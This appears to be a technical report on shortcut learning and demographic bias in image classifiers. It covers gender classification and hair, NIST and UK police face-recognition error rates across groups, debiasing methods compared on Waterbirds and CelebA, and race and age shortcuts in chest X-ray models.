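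The generator had its own correlations. It often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why longer hair did not increase errors on men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not account for them. If the networks used earrings as a cue for women, this would have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour. The raters may also have relied on hair to judge gender, in which case the study would underestimate how often hair causes classification errors.

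### Where the two studies disagree

Both teams found that changing skin tone alone has little effect on gender classifiers, but they disagree about hair. Muthukumar and colleagues say hair was not the main cause of the gap, while Balakrishnan and colleagues say it probably explains why the gap seemed to depend on skin tone.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs have short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46% in their version of the collection. Under a stricter definition of short, hair length and skin colour are more closely linked, so hair length can explain more of the gap.

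The experiments also left other possible causes open. The synthetic faces varied in skin tone, but nobody measured or controlled the shape of the lips or cheekbones, which Muthukumar and colleagues suspected of contributing to the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not show that the gap among real politicians disappears when women with the same hair are compared. For Watson the gap remained, with an error rate of 8% for dark-skinned women with long hair and 0.5% for light-skinned women with long hair. Most likely, hair length caused part of the gap and other features of the face, perhaps including make-up, caused the rest.

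Like the chest drains that Olesen and colleagues studied, hair length is unevenly distributed across demographic groups. Relying on it also limits generalisation, because a classifier that does so will become less accurate on women wherever more of them have short hair, even if nothing else about them changes. But neither team trained a classifier to rely less on hair, so their results do not show that doing so would close the gap.

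The remedy depends on which cues caused the errors. Based on the observational audit, the remedy would be to add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding more photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and of children and teenagers. Researchers disagree about how much improving the data can help.

An observational audit is still the right way to find out whom the errors affect. A classifier that mistakes a dark-skinned woman for a man makes the same mistake whether it relies on her hair or her skin, and using it could amount to indirect discrimination in either case. However, the audit's results apply only to people like those in the test, and middle-aged politicians from Scandinavia and Africa may not resemble the people who will use a product in the United States.

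More recent work has tried to make observational audits more informative by recording more about each person. FHIBE, a collection of photographs that Sony published in *Nature* in November 2025, has detailed annotations, and its subjects gave their consent. Some models that Sony's researchers tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers identified these people's more varied hairstyles as a likely factor. This agrees with the earlier findings about hair, but it does not isolate the effect of hair as an experiment could.

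### Recognising individuals

A gender classifier sorts faces into two categories, while a face recognition system checks whether two photographs show the same person. The recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar the two templates are. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the system reports a match.

A face-matching system, which scores how similar two photographs are, can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when photographs of different people score above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The consequences depend on the use. A false match could let a stranger unlock a phone or make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match could delay a traveller at a border.

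In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups, according to the agency's announcement, which appears in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). The study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Only the police photographs came with a record of race. For the others, NIST (2019) used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

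The differences remain. *Face Recognition*, a June presentation by NIST scientist Grother (2026), gives false match rates for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. The threshold was the same for everyone, and each rate is for pairs of different men born in the same country.

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
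| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm's false match rate, how often it mistook one person for another, was about 15 times as high for Ghana as for Poland. The rate was about 1 in 2,400 for a man from Ghana and a man from Nigeria, but about 1 in a million for a man from Ghana and a man from Poland, so the algorithm hardly ever confused people from different parts of the world.

Small differences grow when a system searches a database, because each search involves many comparisons. Suppose that a search compares a photograph with 1,000 other men from the same country, that none of them is the man in the photograph, and that the comparisons are independent. At the rates in the table, the chance of at least one false match is

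1 − (1 − 1/24,000)^1,000 ≈ 4% for men from Poland

1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000 ≈ 48% for men from Ghana

Not every system searches in this way, so NIST also tests searches directly. In one test that Grother presents, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

### The UK police test

British police use face recognition to compare photographs from sources such as security cameras and doorbells with pictures of people they have arrested. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month on a national database of about 19 million pictures. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and an investigating officer then review.

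The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a Home Office-commissioned test of this software. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mainly actors and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 police pictures. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people, and equal numbers of women and men, so no group could have more false matches simply because it had more pictures.

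With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a system without a threshold always returns a match, even when the person is not in the database, so the researchers also measured performance at several thresholds. The table shows missed matches at a threshold of 0.9, where there were no false matches, and false matches at 0.8, where there were enough to compare.

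| Group | Searches that missed the right person (threshold 0.9) | Searches that returned a wrong person (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The false match rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%). Some of these figures are imprecise because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, but the differences between White people and the other two groups are too large to be due to chance.

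No threshold in the test removed the gaps in both false matches and missed matches. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated false matches but increased missed matches from 1% to 8% overall, with the largest increase among Black men. The risk from a false match falls on the person in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. The National Physical Laboratory points out that the person in the search photograph is not directly harmed. Most people wrongly suggested were from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so who bears this risk also depends on which groups police search for most.

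Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully argued for keeping a setting they knew to be biased, because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia and says the algorithm can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

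In the meantime, the Home Office relies on human reviewers to catch false matches. This is a weak safeguard, since Grother notes that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces and that software is generally much better at it, especially when the reviewer has little experience of the demographic group. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that in November 2026 the inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

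### Are false matches a shortcut?

Image quality explains many missed matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the agency's tests, describes how poor photography can create gaps between groups. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people from a bad angle. The image then lacks the information needed to recognise the person, and making the algorithm rely less on some cue would not restore it.

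False matches, by contrast, vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes them mainly to similarity between faces. Poor images can add to the problem, and Grother shows a case where very low resolution made two different people look alike to an algorithm. But image quality can hardly explain the UK results, because the volunteers' photographs were generally good. Skin tone alone can't explain them either, because the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

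NIST says that one possible cause is a shortage of people from a group in the training data. Developers often train a recognition network to tell thousands of people apart. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 people in the training data are East Asian women. The network could use features these women share to rule out the other 995 people, and would then need only a few finer details to tell the five apart. In a database with thousands of East Asian women, the shared features would not distinguish them, and the network might not have learned enough finer details to do so.

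In this example, membership of a demographic group works as a shortcut to identity. The same facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the network was trained on too few of these faces. NIST's 2019 tests gave some support to an explanation based on training data, since algorithms developed in Asia did not have the same dramatic gap between Asian and White faces. But developers in Asia probably trained on more Asian faces, which would help under either explanation, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

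A more direct test would be to train the network to produce templates that contain no information about the group. If it had been using group membership in place of finer details, it should now have to learn those details, and false matches within the group should become rarer. If the details were too hard to learn from so few people, these false matches would remain, and the network might also begin to confuse people from different groups.

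## Methods that reduce reliance on a shortcut, and what they achieve

Developers can weaken a shortcut by changing how much each training example counts, the training objective, what information the network keeps, or only the final layer, which turns features into a prediction. Researchers have mostly compared these methods on CelebA and Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the water birds are on water and 95% of the land birds are on land. The smallest group, water birds on land, has only 56 images. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues knew what the shortcut was because they chose the backgrounds, which is seldom possible with real data.

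### Reweighting the cells

The simplest method multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight that depends on its cell. If y is the label and v is the attribute, a common choice is

weight = P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v)

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that the cell would have if label and attribute were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. In CelebA, 14.9% of the people in the training photographs are blond and 41.9% are men, but blond men make up only 0.85%. The weights for a rare cell and a common one are:

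- blond men: 0.149 × 0.419 / 0.0085 ≈ 7.3
- women without blond hair: 0.851 × 0.581 / 0.440 ≈ 1.1

With these weights, 14.9% of both men and women count as blond, so sex no longer helps to predict hair colour. Makar and D'Amour used the same formula in their pneumonia experiment.

A more aggressive version gives every cell the same total weight. Each photograph of a blond man then counts about 29 times, and photographs showing blond hair carry half the total weight, so the method also corrects for the rarity of blond hair. Developers can get a similar effect by drawing examples from each cell equally often, or by discarding examples until the cells are the same size.

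Reweighting training examples has little effect on a network that has memorised them, because a loss of zero stays zero however heavily the example is weighted. Reweighting therefore works best with a method that limits memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large network parameters or a short training run.

### Training for the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst cell. It looks for the model f that minimises

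max over cells g of [mean loss of f on the examples in g]

Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each cell an adjustable weight. At each step, the algorithm draws an example and multiplies its cell's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the network in proportion to that cell's weight. With a step size of 0.5, a loss of 2 multiplies the weight by about 2.7, and a loss of 0.1 by about 1.05.

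Fixed weights favour rare cells on the assumption that they are the hard ones, whereas group DRO sets its weights according to the losses. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. On this dataset, drawing equally from every cell gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised a rare cell at the expense of others.

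Group DRO, like reweighting, can fail when a network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA until the networks fitted every training photograph, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and standard training. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so group DRO had no worst group to concentrate on. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%.

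*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the groups are demographic, minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimax fairness, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Minimax fairness does not require equal error rates, but worst-group accuracy limits how unequal they can be. If accuracy is at least 89% in every cell, all the error rates lie between 0% and 11%, so they cannot differ between groups by more than 11 percentage points.

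### Removing the attribute with an adversary

Adversarial removal tries to prevent the network from encoding the attribute at all. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the main network's internal features. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the main network minimises

label loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the importance of hiding the attribute. The main network therefore benefits from features that predict the label well and leave the adversary guessing.

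These aims can conflict. In CelebA, 94% of blond people are women, so a network that recognises blond hair perfectly also reveals a good deal about sex. The adversary would push the network to discard some of the information it needs to recognise hair colour. One remedy is to give the adversary the true hair colour as an input, so that the main network is penalised only for revealing more about sex than hair colour does. This changes the method's goal from independence to separation.

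Even if an adversary fails to find the information, a stronger network might. None of the 20 methods in *Change is Hard* is adversarial, which makes it harder to compare the performance of adversarial methods with theirs.

### Retraining the last layer

A typical image network computes a long list of features, and its last layer adds them up with different weights to choose a label. Kirichenko and colleagues change only this last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

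1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a separate set of examples with known cells, keep all of the smallest cell, and randomly cut the others to the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most features.

The researchers repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the results. The balanced sets can be very small. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so each new last layer learns from 728 photographs.

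A few hundred photographs are unlikely to teach a network to recognise hair. If retraining on them fixes most of the errors, the network must already have encoded hair colour but given it too little weight. The same reasoning applies to Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues' networks recognised the birds well once the backgrounds were removed.

Those networks might have learned about birds earlier, when they were trained on a large general collection of images. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks trained from scratch. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had 0% accuracy in the worst cell. Even so, a new last layer could predict the label with high accuracy when the bottom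 half showed another digit or an item of clothing. It was less accurate with cars and trucks, unless the training data contained at least a few counter-examples.

A network can therefore fail badly on a group even when it has the information it needs. It can also learn to rely less on a shortcut while still encoding it. After DFR, a network still encodes the background, but the background has less influence on its answer.

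Retraining only a network's last layer cannot add features that the rest of the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a network classify objects by shape rather than texture. When shape and texture indicated different answers, the original network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%.

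### Inferring cells from early mistakes

All of these methods require attribute labels for at least some examples. Just Train Twice (JTT) does not need them during training because it uses early mistakes as a sign of rare cells. Developers train a network briefly, collect the examples it gets wrong, then train a new network that gives those examples more weight.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, and suppose the first network follows the cue except in a small share of cases, ε. The share of its mistakes that are counter-examples is then

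(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, about 72% of the first network's mistakes would be counter-examples. Among 1,000 images, it would misclassify 49 of the 50 counter-examples and 19 of the other 950. If ε were 0.2, it would misclassify 40 counter-examples and 190 others, and only 17% of its mistakes would be counter-examples. The first network's mistakes are therefore useful only if it depends heavily on the shortcut, so the length of the first training run is important.

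Garg and colleagues use mistakes to divide a network into branches for easy and hard examples. The hard branches received 82% of the land birds on water and 73% of the blond men. Other methods search for rare combinations like these by grouping examples with similar internal features.

### The original results

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy from papers published between 2019 and 2022. The figures for standard training, equal sampling and group DRO come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for JTT and DFR come from a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

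| Method | Use of cell labels | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Choosing the model | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling from cells | Training and choosing the model | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing the model | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| JTT | Choosing the model | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
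| DFR | Last layer and settings | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Every method greatly improved accuracy on the worst cell but lowered average accuracy, with each cell weighted by its share of the training data. A small drop in the average can affect many people. On CelebA's test set, group DRO made about 74 fewer errors on blond men than standard training did, but about 470 more on everyone else.

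### A larger comparison

The original papers used different settings, and even their baseline results differ. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 63.7% worst-group accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues'. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) also reports large differences from published scores, though it retrained only the last layers and pooled its test data differently.

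Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods more evenly, training more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and retrained the best version three times. In their main comparison, no method had any information about the attribute, so methods that need cells, such as group DRO and DFR, had to treat each label as a single group.

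Under these conditions, the improvements were much smaller. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for DFR, the best method. On CelebA, JTT scored 48.3%, below the 57.6% of standard training and far below the 81.1% in its original paper. Sampling equal numbers of blond and non-blond people gave 74.1%, the best CelebA score in the comparison. This supports the earlier evidence that the overall rarity of blond hair causes part of the problem.

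The benefit of rebalancing depended on the problem in the data. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from three other problems: a rare label, a rare attribute, and an attribute missing from the training data. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 points for rare labels. It made no difference for rare attributes and slightly lowered accuracy for missing ones. Rebalancing the training of the features improved accuracy for rare attributes by 1.1 points.

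On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays where rare attributes are the main problem, no method in the comparison beat standard training by more than 0.1 points. A demographic group with too few members in the training data resembles a rare attribute, so DFR's success on Waterbirds does not mean that a network has always learned enough about every group.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 men are blond, and a classifier recognises 18 of them but also labels 69 of the other 980 as blond. It is at least 90% accurate among both blond and non-blond men, yet only 18 of its 87 "blond" predictions, or 21%, are correct. If the label were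 a disease, most of the men it flagged would be healthy.

### Working without cell labels

Cell labels are useful both for training a model and for choosing among trained models. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If they choose by average accuracy, they may discard the versions that do best on the rare cells.

Across six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by average accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best possible choice. Selecting them by accuracy on the label they classified least accurately, which requires no knowledge of the attribute, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. With this method, the gap was largest on CelebA, at 5.0 points, perhaps because blond men are only 6% of blond people and so have little effect on accuracy for the blond label.

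Imperfect labels can also help. In another experiment, Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to CelebA using labels for whether each person was wearing lipstick, but not for the person's sex. They also included four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 cells in all. Worst-group accuracy across the four original cells was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used labels for sex and 37.8% for standard training.

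Leaving a relevant group out of group DRO is riskier. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two results: either standard training already solves the reduced problem, or some solution to it serves the omitted group worse than standard training would. Protecting the known groups therefore does not guarantee protection for the others, although the result does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

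Recent methods recover much of the performance that older ones lose without attribute labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither training nor model selection uses those labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| DFR, balanced by label only | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | 91.0% | 81.9% |
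| MARLA (2026) | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| SAGE (2026) | 89.5% | 85.7% |

MARLA, Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to held-out examples to whose correct label the network assigns a low probability. It finds the few directions in the network's features along which these examples vary most, then corrects the last layer only in those directions. Restricting the correction seems to matter, since an unrestricted version reached only 82.0% on Waterbirds. MARLA's average accuracy on CelebA was 95.2%, about the same as for standard training, so improving accuracy in the worst cell does not always require lowering the average.

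*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) groups similar-looking training images within each label into clusters, then trains an image generator to imitate each cluster. It adds generated images for the small clusters to the training data, and uses a balanced set of generated images in place of the labelled examples that DFR needs. The clusters may not match the real cells. On Waterbirds, an average of 93.7% of the images in a cluster shared a background, but this is weak evidence that the clustering found the backgrounds, because putting all birds of one type in a single cluster would give 95%.

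No method can infer combinations of label and shortcut feature that are absent from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that almost every existing method tested did much worse on Waterbirds when the training data had no birds on the "wrong" background. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, for example, fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. The paper's remedy, as its title indicates, is to swap the backgrounds, which creates the missing combinations but requires knowing that the background is the problem.

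### Finding an unknown shortcut

Some methods search a network's features for the cue that misled it, because inferring which examples the network gets wrong does not reveal that cue. *ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang, compares examples that have different labels but receive the same prediction. Whatever these examples share in the network's features may be a shortcut, since it cannot be what defines the label. The method learns a small set of such features, then retrains the last layer so that those features alone no longer predict the label.

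In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) leave the network's weights unchanged. They break its internal activity into recurring visual patterns and calculate how that activity would have to change to correct each mistake. If the network mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird, the correction may mainly add signs of water, because the bird is already in the picture. If it makes the opposite mistake, the correction may remove those signs. A pattern that corrections consistently add in the first case and remove in the second is probably a shortcut.

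Suppressing the identified patterns raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA. The patterns clearly matched the background on Waterbirds but matched sex only weakly on CelebA, where no correlation exceeded 0.4. The network may have been using narrower cues than sex, or the method may have failed to isolate a characteristic spread over the whole face. The CelebA improvement also amounts to only about 19 more correct classifications among the 180 blond men in the test set.

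A single network may use different cues for different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, found several distinct patterns of shortcut use in the same dataset, which an average over all images would hide. Suppressing the image regions linked to these shortcuts while amplifying the relevant ones generally narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. But their method requires a network trained to predict the sensitive attribute, so developers must already know which attribute to investigate.

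### Do these benchmarks measure fairness?

Waterbirds tests whether a method can stop a network from using a known cue. It contains no people, so it cannot measure demographic fairness. Results on it are relevant to fairness only if a similar cue causes the gap between groups of people.

CelebA does involve a protected attribute, sex, and a classifier with the same accuracy for all four combinations of sex and hair colour would satisfy equalised odds for sex. But the benchmark's score depends mainly on blond men, and mistaking their hair colour does them little harm. The score also leaves out race, age and how often a "blond" prediction is correct. With only 180 blond men in the test set, the difference between SAGE's 85.7% and group DRO's 88.9% is about six people, so small differences between methods mean little.

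CivilComments comes closer to a realistic harm, because wrongly removing comments that mention a minority can silence discussion about that minority. Worst-group accuracy has improved only modestly: DFR reached 70.1% in 2022, and MARLA, which used cell labels to choose the model, reached 72.9% in 2026. MARLA still mislabels more than a quarter of the comments in the worst cell.

Success on the standard benchmarks may not carry over to demographic groups. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested methods on GRACE, an international registry of patients hospitalised with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They defined groups by age and sex, and used the group labels to choose every method's settings. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. All 11 existing alternatives did worse, including JTT, which reached 90.2% despite having beaten standard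 training by a wide margin on Waterbirds. Only MARLA did better, at 95.0%. Standard training may have done so well because the heart data contained no strong shortcut. Giving extra weight to misclassified patients would then mostly have emphasised unusual or mislabelled cases.

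## Medical imaging: demographic shortcuts measured across hospitals

Chest X-rays allow a fuller test of the argument than photographs of faces, because several hospitals have published large collections of them with diagnoses and patients' ages and sexes. Researchers can train a classifier on one hospital's images, try to remove a shortcut, and measure the fairness gaps at that hospital and at others. Much of this work responds to findings that X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in some groups than in others, and that a network can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

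### Who goes undiagnosed

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three American collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (Boston), CheXpert (Stanford) and one from the NIH, and on all 707,626 images combined. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is an ill patient classified as healthy. If a hospital used the classifier to decide which patients doctors see first, that patient would have to wait.

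In the Boston data, this error was more common for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often more common still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The NIH data were an exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its scientists are studying, and few of the test images came from people over 80.

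The groups with the most missed illness generally had the fewest false alarms, so the classifier called these patients healthy too often. Noisier predictions can't explain this pattern, because noise would increase both kinds of error. Some of these groups looked better off by another measure. Among patients the classifier cleared, a smaller share of women than of men were actually ill, and a smaller share of younger patients than of older ones, because illness was less common in these groups to begin with.

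The study's labels are a weakness because software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports may also reflect doctors' failures to diagnose women, Black patients and poorer patients, so the measured gaps could differ from the true ones.

### Reading race from an image

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks could also predict race from images taken at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

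The researchers could not find the cue that the networks used to predict race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body mass index reached 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, had little effect on the networks' predictions. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race, and a network could still do so after a filter had removed everything except fine detail, which left no anatomy that a person could recognise.

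Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, suspected that networks infer race from other differences between patients. A network trained on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

The researchers then varied the sex ratio in the data. When the share of men was the same among White patients and other patients, the AUC for telling the two groups apart was 0.57. The AUC rose to about 0.84 as they moved towards a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every other patient was a woman. This was roughly the AUC for predicting sex, apparently because the network had learned to tell men from women. Varying the racial mix had little effect on predictions of sex, so race seems to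 have added almost no signal.

Illness may work the same way. At Cedars-Sinai, 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients had chronic kidney disease in their records. A simple model given only a list of diagnoses separated White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as networks trained on that hospital's videos.

These results may not carry over to X-rays, from which race is much easier to predict. But Gichoya and colleagues tested recorded diagnoses and measurements, and an image can show things the record leaves out, such as how severe an illness is. They acknowledge that many small differences could together explain part of their result.

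The way staff take and process an image could also reveal race. If Black patients were more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, a network could learn to associate that kind of image with Black patients. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that such settings affect the prediction of race, and that reducing their influence reduces the bias in underdiagnosis. The settings are probably not the whole explanation, since Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race with networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site. But developers can correct for them without having to decide whether a model may use race.

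### Encoding is not use

Since classifiers can predict race, a disease classifier might miss diagnoses because it recognises a patient's race and uses it as a shortcut. To find out whether a classifier encodes race, researchers usually retrain only its last layer to predict race instead of disease. Gichoya and colleagues found that disease classifiers retrained this way can predict race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that this test can't show whether the classifier uses the information. The new layer may combine the features in a way that the classifier's original layer never did.

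To see why, suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, a and b. Disease raises both by 1, while being a man raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1.

| Patient | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy man | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ill woman | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ill man | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A disease classifier that adds the two numbers gives men and women with the same diagnosis the same score. A new layer that subtracts one from the other can identify every patient's sex, even though the disease classifier doesn't use sex. A classifier that relied only on *a* would give a healthy man the same score as an ill woman. The features encode sex equally well in both cases, and only the last layer differs.

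A classifier can't use information that its features do not contain, so encoding is necessary for a demographic shortcut. It is not sufficient.

### How much of the gap comes from the test patients

Glocker and colleagues also questioned the gaps themselves. Black patients in the Boston and Stanford collections are younger on average than White patients and have a different mix of diseases. The researchers therefore resampled each test set so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. They used one cut-off for everyone, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%.

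| Error | Test data | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patient labelled "no finding" | Boston, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| | Stanford, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed pleural effusion | Boston, original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| | Boston, resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| | Stanford, original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
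| | Stanford, resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |

Resampling nearly removed the gap for "no finding" but left most of the gap for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers think the "no finding" gap came mainly from the make-up of the test data. A network trained at Stanford and tested in Boston supports this, because it produced the same figures for Black and White patients (25% and 19%) as the network trained in Boston. The comparison is not decisive, since both networks could have learned the same shortcut from their training data.

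Changing the share of healthy patients can't by itself alter an error rate calculated only from ill patients, so the correction must have worked mainly through the patients' ages and the mix of diseases among the ill. Perhaps illness is harder to see in younger patients, and the classifier missed illness in more Black patients because more of them were young.

If so, making the network forget race would not help them. But the original figures still show who bears the errors at that hospital.

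### Shortcut testing

Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues applied to acne, is a more direct way to find out whether a classifier uses an attribute it encodes. It compares versions of a classifier that encode the attribute to different degrees, to test whether the fairness gap changes with the encoding.

The researchers varied the encoding by adding a second output that predicts the patient's age. Training normally adjusts the network's features to improve every output. The researchers amplified the adjustments from the age output to make the features encode age more strongly, and reversed them to make the features encode it less. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

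The main experiment concerned pleural effusion in the NIH collection. An ordinary classifier encoded age weakly. When its last layer was replaced with one trained to estimate age, the average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. Even so, performance on effusion and two other labels varied by about 11% to 22% with each decade of age.

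The researchers repeated the test on two altered versions of the training data, one that exaggerated the link between age and effusion and one that removed it. The table shows the correlation between the strength of the age encoding and the size of the fairness gap.

| Training data | Average age difference, ill and healthy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Exaggerated link | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
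| Balanced by age | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |

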